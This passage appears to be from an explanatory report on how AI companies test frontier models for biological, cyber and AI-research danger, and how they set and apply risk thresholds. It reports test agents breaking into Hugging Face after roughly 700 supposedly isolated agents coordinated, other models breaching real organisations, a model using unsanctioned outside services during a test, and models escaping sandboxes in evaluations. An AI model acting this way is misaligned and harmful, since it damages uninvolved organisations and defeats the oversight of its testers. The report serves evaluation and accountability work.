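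The models have also changed since the trial ended in August 2025. Participants got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the trial's last weeks, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. In a follow-up survey by Parry and colleagues, the median forecast was that 7 percent of novices with models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, rising to 11 percent in 2030. The same forecasters had greatly overestimated the models in the original trial, so they may now have overcorrected.

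### Trials by AI companies

Companies have run trials of their own, mostly on planning. In an early trial in 2024, OpenAI had 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students work on questions about biological threats, some with GPT-4 and some without. Those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. As in the laboratory trial, the result is consistent with either a small benefit or none.

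In Anthropic's 2025 trials, novices were asked to plan how someone might acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that participants with Claude did notably better, and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants. In a group of ten, one unusually able person can noticeably shift the average. A grader also can't tell from a written plan which steps would have failed in a laboratory.

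Anthropic later ran tests with trained biologists. The Future of Life Institute reports that, for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested whether models could act as an "expert creative biologist" and had experts with PhDs write a step-by-step procedure for reconstructing a difficult virus. In a trial for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that biologists with a model earned 64 percent of the available marks, compared with 37 percent for biologists with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable. This suggests that people with training can benefit considerably from a model, but the trial again measured only written plans. Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing experts' laboratory work with and without a model.

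According to the institute's summer 2026 index, none of the flagship models it assessed had an uplift trial. Yet among Google DeepMind's biology tests, the index lists preliminary laboratory results from Panoplia Laboratories. Panoplia is the former name of Active Site, as Parry and colleagues note, and its trial is almost certainly the one that Hong and colleagues describe. Like that trial, the one Google DeepMind mentions randomised novices, had a comparison group with only the internet, used models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had funding from the Frontier Model Forum.

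The two statements in the index are therefore compatible. Google DeepMind's flagship was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the people in the trial had used Gemini 2.5. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company acknowledged that the results concerned an earlier model but called them "a useful signal". They are useful for judging a newer model only if it helps novices about as much as the old one did. Outside organisations ran the trial, but it also had ties to the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include companies with models in the trial, helped to fund it and had one representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design.

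Trials are rare partly because they take so long. A company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while the Active Site trial took eight weeks to run and more than a year of work by a team of four. Money seems to be a smaller obstacle. The METR post puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench's written questions. It proposes running large trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check the faster written tests. If a trial showed more uplift than expected, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but not on one whose weights people had already downloaded.

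### How much does hands-on skill protect us?

The case for reassurance depends heavily on the idea that laboratory work requires skills a chatbot can't teach. Hong and colleagues, citing a 2025 essay by Ho and Berg of the research institute Epoch AI, say that benchmarks don't measure hands-on skill or the practical difficulty of carrying out a procedure. Zhang and colleagues think models may already be weakening the protection that the need for these skills provides.

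Part of the disagreement comes from using "tacit knowledge" for two different things. Experts know many tricks that never appear in published procedures but that they can explain when asked. A model can learn these from manuals and forums, and a written test can check whether it has. OpenAI's multiple-choice test, Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting, presumably measures this kind of knowledge. Experts also have trained hands and eyes, which beginners can develop only by practising, and no written test measures how well a model helps them do so.

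The laboratory trial gives each side some support. Before the results came out, the median virologist in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 30 percent of novices to finish with the internet alone and 40 percent with models. In the trial, 6.6 percent finished with the internet alone and 5.2 percent with models, so the virologists had greatly underestimated how hard the work would be for beginners. This suggests that experts may no longer notice how much skill they use.

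But growing cells, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, was easier than the organisers had expected. More than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. The task requires keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, both standard examples of tacit skills. The novices evidently learned enough of these skills from videos and repeated attempts.

The models were a major reason participants did badly at assembling DNA. They often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models ordered their first materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to order the right ones. Choosing the right materials depends on reasoning rather than manual skill, and developers can improve a model's reasoning without giving its users any practice at the bench.

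AI tools for biology do seem to be improving. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than its best earlier model on LAB-Bench questions about assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology software that makes fewer errors in analysing sequences. Neither result shows that novices would now succeed, since they would still have to do the physical work. But a company can't assume that lack of hands-on skill will stop novices using a new model just because novices failed with its 2025 predecessor. To make that argument, the company would have to show which tasks stopped people in the trial and test whether the new model helps with them.

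## Cyber and AI-research tests and what they show about real work

A model can do much of the work of hacking and AI research itself by writing and running programs, so testers can set it tasks that are close to the real ones, whereas biology tests have to stand in for work that people do by hand. Testers can also compare the results with what models have done outside tests, because models broke into real organisations in 2026 and now write much of the code at the companies that build them.

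### From quizzes to real software

The simplest cyber tests ask questions about computer security. They measure what a model knows and leave out whether it can use the knowledge.

Capture-the-flag challenges do require the model to use it, but strong models now solve nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96 percent on Cybench, a public collection of these challenges. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company has retired the two tests it used for its "High" cyber threshold, including its own set of capture-the-flag challenges, because both are saturated. A high score never proved that a model was dangerous, since the solver knows there is a planted flaw to find. But now that strong models score so high, a company can no longer use these challenges to argue that such a model is harmless.

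The next group of tests uses real software with known flaws. In each of ExploitGym's 869 challenges, the model gets a program's source code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to turn these into a working attack on a remote machine. Claude Mythos Preview did best when ExploitGym first came out, solving about 17 percent of a slightly larger set of challenges. GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for security work, scored 48.5 percent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber's predecessor scored 32.1 percent.

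ExploitGym doesn't test whether a model can find a flaw. Tests on known flaws may also partly measure memory, because a model may have read about the flaws in training. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated. In one challenge, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that.

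OpenAI then built a second version using only flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Memory therefore can't explain all of Astra's ability, though it may explain the perfect score.

Simulated networks test whether a model can carry out a long series of steps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, built a 32-step practice attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete one of the institute's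 end-to-end simulations. The institute took this as a sign that recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

Success on a long chain of steps can come suddenly. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and the model gets only one try at each. A model that succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time will complete the whole attack in about 3 percent of attempts (0.9³²), while one that succeeds 96 percent of the time will complete it in about 27 percent. Real attempts allow some retries, so these figures are only illustrative, but a model that has failed ten times in a row may need only a modest improvement to start succeeding.

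A practice network is also easier to attack than a real one in some ways. It usually has no staff to notice the intruder and respond, and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the model. Real networks are larger and messier, and contain systems that test designers didn't think to include.

### Attempts on hardened targets

In the most realistic tests, a model tries to find new flaws in software that people use. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. The makers of both had added protections against attack. Up to 64 copies of the model could work together. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas or tell the model where to look.

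Astra broke out of the browser's protective isolation after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from limited access to the machine.

Because the experts checked the target, readers know the first success was against a weaker browser than the public uses. The tests still gave Astra some advantages. Attackers don't always have a program's source code, and they may not be able to pay to run 64 copies of a model for a day and a half.

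Irregular, a security company that OpenAI asked to test Astra, reached a more cautious conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", chosen different targets or given the model different amounts of time. OpenAI had a good reason to withhold the products' names, which was to protect systems that may still have the flaws, but without the names outsiders can't tell why the two results differ.

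The table compares Astra with its predecessor on OpenAI's tests and Irregular's.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how programs function without their source code, four attempts (SRE-Bench) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Breaking software of the type that isolates a model (Sandbox Bench) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Attacking real software and hardware (FrontierCyber) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
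| The hardest FrontierCyber challenges | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once (CyScenarioBench) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Evasion, average success | 51% | 52% |

Astra improved greatly at finding and exploiting flaws but hardly at all at evading detection. A company that reported only its tests of finding and exploiting flaws might make the model look more useful to an attacker than it is, because intruders can do less damage if defenders catch them early. But evasion may matter much less to an attacker who wants to break in and steal something quickly.

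Companies can also interpret similar abilities differently. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", its highest level, largely because of the new flaws it found and exploited. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Claude Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card, but Anthropic saw "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". Finding a new flaw with established techniques presumably doesn't count as a novel capability. If so, Anthropic's statement could be true of a model that finds many new flaws, and it wouldn't imply that Claude Opus 5.5 is weak at hacking.

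The strongest evidence of ability now comes from outside the tests. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. The researchers also produced working attacks for 948 flaws in the kernel of the Linux operating system. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classed all 81 of the browser's flaws as high severity and has fixed many. Its classification is especially useful because Mozilla knows the software and did not build the model. But it doesn't show how much of the work the model did alone, since people at OpenAI chose the target and used the results.

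### What the 2026 breaches confirm

Events in July 2026 provided an unplanned check on one of these verdicts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" in cyber. OpenAI said it stopped short of "Critical" partly because the model had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not turned them into a complete attack "under the conditions tested". The company warned that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

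Between July 11 and 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI traced the attack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack.

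At the end of July, Anthropic similarly disclosed that its models Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and one internal model, had breached three real organisations during tests going back to April. Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly, so the models could reach systems outside the tests.

These breaches confirm that models can break into organisations that had not agreed to a test or arranged their systems to suit one, so success in cyber tests can't be explained only by artificial targets. The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in how companies measure ability. Most benchmarks score one agent, or the best of a few separate attempts, but hundreds of agents that share what they learn may manage things that none could do alone.

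The breach doesn't prove that OpenAI's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol was wrong. The verdict depended on attacks against hardened browsers, and breaking into a company's network is a different task. The unreleased model may also have done the hardest parts. But the breach showed within days that a model rated "not Critical" could still play a part in an undirected attack on a real company.

The incidents are weaker evidence of what an attacker could do with the same models. The agents had OpenAI's computing power and had been made less likely to refuse requests. A customer of the released product would have to get past its refusals and the systems that monitor conversations, and could lose the account. An attacker who stole the model would avoid those obstacles but would have to pay for computing power. A criminal also has to turn access into money without getting caught. The agents faced no penalty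 for being noticed, and Hugging Face did detect and contain the intrusion.

No one can calculate a success rate from these cases, because companies disclosed the breaches but not how many times a model had a similar opportunity and failed or did not try. Four breached organisations could mean that models succeed often or that they succeed very rarely over an enormous number of tests.

Behaviour that is rare in a single run can be likely to occur at least once across many runs. OpenAI designed a test to tempt GPT-6 Cyber into attacking a system outside its task. Without special safety instructions, the model refrained from attacking in 99.93 percent of runs. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 0.07 percent chance of attacking, there would be about a 57 percent chance that at least one would attack. This is only an illustration, because real agents influence one another and meet different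 temptations. In the same test, the model never attacked when it had the safety instructions that OpenAI uses in the released product.

During a UK AI Security Institute test on a practice network, GPT-5.6 Sol used outside internet services in ways the institute considered unsanctioned, according to OpenAI. The model was trying to complete the exercise, and part of what it set up didn't work. But if a model can get outside help, its score no longer measures only what it can do within the practice network.

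### AI research as a set of tasks

A test of AI research has to represent work that can take months and has goals that change along the way. RE-Bench, the task suite that Google DeepMind has relied on, supplies the problem, a starting solution and the scoring method. It therefore tests the engineering within an experiment, but not the ability to decide which experiment to run, notice that a result is misleading, or manage a large and expensive training run.

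Those omissions mattered less when models did badly on RE-Bench, because a model that can't improve a short program in eight hours is unlikely to be able to run a research programme. But Claude Opus 4.6 got a near-perfect score on the pass-or-fail version, and a model could do that whether it could automate research or was only a very good engineer. Google DeepMind's high alert threshold may delay the problem, but the test still leaves out the same parts of the job.

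OpenAI tests models on samples of its own staff's work. Its most informative test uses 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments that took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI chose debugging because mistakes in experiments waste computing time, and because a model can fix them without building anything new. It expects models to improve at debugging earlier than at other parts of research, so the test should give some warning.

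Astra solved 32 of the 41 bugs (78.05 percent). OpenAI said that this was better than GPT-5.6 Sol but still below the level that would suggest "High" ability in AI self-improvement. OpenAI gave numerical thresholds for its biology tests, but it didn't give one in its discussion of this result, so a reader can't tell how far below the level Astra scored.

The rest of the suite covers writing fast code for OpenAI's own hardware, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving an existing model within five hours, and competing in machine-learning competitions. OpenAI acknowledges that success on the small training task does not show that a model can design and run training at the scale of the company's leading models. OpenAI dropped two older tests, one because it was nearly saturated and the other partly because some of its questions turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions.

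Real bugs are better evidence than invented puzzles because OpenAI knows how long the bugs delayed its researchers. But every bug in the set has a known answer, so the set can't include problems that nobody at the company has solved or mistakes that nobody has noticed, and those may slow research more.

### Anthropic's twofold acceleration

The forum post *wunan's shortform* discusses an Anthropic system card in which all the AI-research tests were also close to saturation. Anthropic no longer uses such tasks to decide whether a model has reached the company's AI-research threshold. It instead asks whether the model can replace its research staff and whether AI has greatly sped up the company's progress.

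Anthropic revised this threshold in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). In its September card for Opus 5.5, it concluded that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers", a conclusion based largely on staff judgement. It added that its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development".

In that second criterion, a twofold acceleration means making as much progress in one year as the company would previously have made in two. The acceleration must be sustained, so a single unusually good model isn't enough. It must also be attributable to AI, which excludes progress that comes from hiring more researchers or buying more computers.

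Anthropic measures progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single number for each model. An analyst plots successive models' scores against time, fits one line to the earlier period and another to the later one, and divides the second slope by the first. If the index rose 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 in the later one, progress became 1.9 times as fast.

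That is also the estimate METR reached when it spent eleven weeks examining the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's figure as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, and it thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

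These findings are consistent with AI either having crossed the threshold or not. If AI caused 60 percent of the extra speed, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.5 times the old rate given a total of 1.9, or about 2.1 times given a total of 2.8. We can't tell from the data which total is right, and nobody has a precise way to separate AI's contribution from that of everything else.

The choice of models also affects the slope. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blogger's commentary on METR's work, points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. Adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation hard to maintain. Outsiders who can see only released models would have missed this change.

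The measure also lags. If AI starts to speed up research today, the index will rise only after the company has trained and tested a better model. The company will need results from several more models to show that the acceleration is sustained, so it may pass the threshold well before it can confirm this with its own measure.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that, from her reading of the evidence and Anthropic's policy, the models appeared to have crossed it.

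### Staff opinions and actual research

Anthropic's other source of evidence is its employees' estimates, which can be very high. In informal polls and interviews, employees using its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, staff had reported half that gain with Mythos 5.

METR had already criticised such evidence. METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also found that people have trouble estimating how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report also relied heavily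 on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

Even if the figure of twelve were accurate, the company's models would not necessarily improve twelve times as fast. Suppose half the time needed to improve a model goes to training runs and experiments that staff can't hurry. If they did everything else twelve times as fast, the whole process would be only about 1.8 times as fast. The real proportions are unknown, but the example shows how a very large gain for individuals could produce roughly the acceleration METR measured.

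Counts of code have a similar weakness. According to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude now writes 90 percent of the company's code. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, has argued that if researchers were strictly limited by work other than coding, faster coding could increase their code output only so far. By that reasoning, a very large increase would suggest that the limits are fairly loose. But extra code can go into ideas that lead nowhere. A commenter in the discussion described testing more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often.

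Anthropic has also tried to measure who directs the work. In September 2026, it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, though people still supervise that work. This is a more direct measure than a count of code, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company would need to show that human researchers who judge the same projects without seeing the ratings usually agree with them.

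OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and had to step in on over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Both companies report AI doing substantial parts of research under human direction.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. Neither company's figures cover this kind of test. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

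Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents fail, and authors may be too hard on work that competes with their own. But the judges knew the questions thoroughly, and they could reject a result that ran without errors yet did not answer the question. An automatic score would often miss that failure. The finding is also consistent with METR's, because AI could double a company's pace by doing the engineering for people who choose the questions and throw out bad answers, long before it could do good research alone.

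### Which tests have the better check

Cyber tests are easier to check against reality than AI-research tests, because people outside the company can often see whether an attack worked. A software maker can confirm whether a newly reported flaw exists, and an organisation that a model breaks into has its own records. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed an intrusion into its systems before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents.

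Real flaws and breaches can prove that a model is more capable than its tests suggested, but they don't show how often criminals will succeed with a model that has safeguards. The absence of known flaws or breaches proves little, because attackers don't announce their successes and a model's maker may not have tried the right target.

Nearly all the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is held by the company doing the research, which has an interest in the result. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed last year without AI, so every estimate depends on a comparison with an earlier period, when other things were also different. The benchmark index makes this comparison somewhat more objective, but it measures only how good the finished models are, not what caused the improvement.

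Outside access helps, though it helps investigators more than readers. METR's investigators could publish their main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would help other companies go faster, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

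His reason is serious, since publicly explaining how to speed up AI research could increase the danger that METR was investigating. It applies less well to numbers that describe the result rather than the method, such as how often human reviewers agree with Claude's ratings of who led a project. Anthropic could also have some teams do randomly chosen projects with less AI help and publish only the difference in how long they took. This would slow the company somewhat, but it would measure AI's contribution far more directly than a poll or a change in slope.

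## What result would count as dangerous

A safety framework usually describes a capability threshold in words, as something a model could do or help someone do, but a test produces a number. The company therefore has to choose a score at which it will conclude, or at least suspect, that its model has reached the threshold. The invented company with the biology quiz set a score of 70 percent but never said what ability that score represented. Real companies more often publish a description of the ability without giving a score.

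### From a sentence to a score

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explicitly separates test scores from capability thresholds. Before running automated tests, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. It then checks the results with slower studies, such as expert questioning or laboratory trials. The findings go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, which can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for more research. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may end the inquiry there. A high score isn't enough to establish that the model has crossed the capability threshold, because the group also uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

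OpenAI defines its two cyber thresholds in words. A model is "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model is "Critical" if it can either find unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. OpenAI once used two automated tests as indicators for "High", but both are now saturated. For "Critical", it has relied largely on experts watching a model attack real software. A commentary titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the "High" threshold "pretty vague" and the "Critical" one "extremely high". It also pointed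 out that a model could greatly strengthen human hackers before it automated anything.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which its system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. Its current policy gives no test score for either. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons. In footnotes on CB-2, Anthropic explains that it has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists.

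Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, one reason was that the model gives specific, usable information that saves even experts a lot of time. This is a good reason for caution, but CB-1 is about people with basic training, who may fail at steps that experts find easy. Anthropic also tested the model with trained biologists, who wrote much better plans with it than without it. That trial is more relevant to CB-2, but no score for a written plan obviously corresponds to replacing a leading specialist. A more direct test would give one team the model and another team a specialist, and compare their work.

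Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels, and it sets separate alert thresholds on its tests as an early warning. As quoted by METR, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" that adds to the expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. For Gemini 3 Pro, the company offered multiple-choice scores, expert questioning through each stage of a scenario, and early laboratory results from an older model. None of this evidence measures expected harm, which depends on how many people would try and how much damage they would do. Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to what people care about than one based on ability alone, but it is harder to tell from a test whether a model has reached it.

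All three companies compare their models with a fixed point in the past. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and CB-2 uses the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline is sensible because if a company compared each new model only with the one before it, every step might look too small for any model to reach the threshold.

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes one way to turn scores into a level of ability. The testers sort challenges by difficulty, run each one several times and plot the success rates. They then find the difficulty at which the model's success rate falls to a figure chosen in advance, such as 10 percent. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of the challenges that take an expert an hour, 30 percent of those that take a day and 12 percent of those that take a week. A 10 percent cutoff puts the model's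 level at a week or more, while a 50 percent cutoff puts it between an hour and a day. Irregular acknowledges that a single number loses information. It also leaves defining threat models for later work, so the method measures how capable a model is but doesn't establish what level would be dangerous.

### Why some tests can only rule danger out

In what follows, a model passes a test if it reaches the score that the company treats as a warning, so a pass is bad news. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its model is dangerous. It has a test that dangerous models pass 95 percent of the time and harmless ones pass 80 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model that passes is dangerous is

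(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) ≈ 0.34

The table applies the same calculation to 1,000 imaginary models, of which 300 are dangerous. In the last row, the testers have elicited the models' abilities poorly, so 40 percent of the dangerous models and 50 percent of the harmless ones fail.

| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that such a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
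| Pass | 285 | 560 | 34% |
| Fail | 15 | 140 | 10% |
| Fail, with poor elicitation | 120 | 350 | 26% |

A pass barely raises the company's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous, because most harmless models pass too. A failure lowers the estimate from 30 to 10 percent, because a dangerous model would rarely fail. Many biology question sets probably work this way, since a model that can help make a weapon should know the basics, but many models that can't help make one know them too. If the company does a poor job of eliciting the model's abilities, even a failure is weak evidence that the model is harmless.

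Other tests are useful only as evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose 40 percent of dangerous models can complete a very hard task and only 1 percent of harmless ones can. A pass then raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 30 percent to about 94 percent, while a failure lowers it only to about 21 percent. Attacking a well-protected browser without help is probably a test of this type.

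A company can run more tests to get the figure below 10 percent. If the model also failed a second test of the first type, and the two results were independent, the chance of danger would fall to under 3 percent. But if the testers used the same weak prompts both times, the results would not be independent, and the second failure would add almost no evidence.

All these figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, because there is no agreed collection of dangerous models to try the tests on. A company could still say whether it thinks each test can raise or lower its estimate, and roughly by how much.

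### What companies do when a model passes

If a model passes a test that can only rule danger out, the company can no longer use the result to argue that the model is safe, but it hasn't learned that the model is dangerous.

A company can replace its test with a harder one, but this works only if a dangerous model would be likely to pass the new test. Suppose the company swaps questions about failed experiments for a requirement to write a complete, flawless plan for a weapon. Models may fail the new test for years, but failing it would be less reassuring than failing the old one, because a flawed plan could still help an attacker who can correct the mistakes.

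A second option is to treat the model as dangerous without deciding whether it is. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it applied stronger safeguards because it could not rule out dangerous biological abilities. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology but said it lacked definitive evidence. Meta later took a precautionary approach to Muse Spark.

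Precaution is a reasonable response when a test can no longer show that a model is safe. It takes some engineering work and annoys some legitimate users, but these burdens are small compared with the harm of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. The burden is much greater at higher thresholds. At "Critical", OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so a company has a much stronger incentive to demand proof before it accepts that label.

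People can disagree about what even the "High" label requires. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber, and outside experts accused it of skipping the protections against misaligned behaviour that its framework requires for large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …*). Both sides could cite the framework, because the column that lists safeguards has no such condition, while the column that explains the risk mentions long-range autonomy.

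A company can also meet a threshold's requirements without saying that a model has crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI-research threshold then in force. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report gave outsiders something to examine even if Anthropic was wrong about whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

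A company needs expert judgement whenever its tests disagree or no longer distinguish between models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision about whether a risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, though reviewers for the Future of Life Institute want OpenAI to remove that power. Experts can consider evidence that test scores miss, but people who want to release a product may find reasons to doubt an inconvenient result. Outsiders can't tell which happened without a written account of what persuaded the experts.

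### How OpenAI came to call Astra "Critical"

OpenAI moved from precaution to a firm finding about GPT-6 Astra within a month. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities. It cited several days of internal tests and expert opinion, but gave no scores. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

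On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet it, citing Astra's results on both versions of ExploitBench and its attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. These results were strong, and attacks on real products can show that a model has a dangerous capability.

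The evidence still doesn't meet the threshold if the threshold is read literally. The first condition requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" critical systems, but the post describes attacks on one browser and one operating system, plus two new flaws in the browser component that ExploitBench covers. OpenAI may have had other results that it didn't publish, or may have inferred that a model able to break two such products could break many. That inference is sensible, but OpenAI didn't state it, and it didn't say which of the two conditions Astra had met. OpenAI's own summary of the finding refers to flaws "across many well-protected systems" and omits the phrase about severity.

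Some outside experts thought OpenAI should have used the "Critical" label earlier. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune that the unreleased model appeared to meet the criteria for it. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said a plain reading of the policy would support that view. But he added that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the flaws used in the attack might not have been severe enough. OpenAI didn't answer when Fortune asked whether the models had reached the threshold. It later said that Astra was the first model to receive the label and had no part in the attack, so the company evidently hadn't given the label to the models that took part.

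The disagreement is about what a few words mean. The attack seems to satisfy the second condition if Hugging Face was a "hardened" target and chaining unknown flaws together counts as a "novel strategy", but not if "hardened" means something like a military network. OpenAI has not published a list of example systems that would settle the question.

The timing also affected what the label required. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt when a "Critical" model lacks adequate safeguards. OpenAI had never formally been in that situation, because it had already tightened its controls by September 1 and declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release in the same post that called the model "Critical". It had slowed down before it was certain, pausing some training for two weeks and continuing smaller-scale work under stricter controls, then restarting its largest training run on August 28. But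 its 2025 framework hadn't specified what safeguards a "Critical" model would need, so outsiders had no earlier standard for checking the claim that Astra's were sufficient.

### Should the thresholds be numbers?

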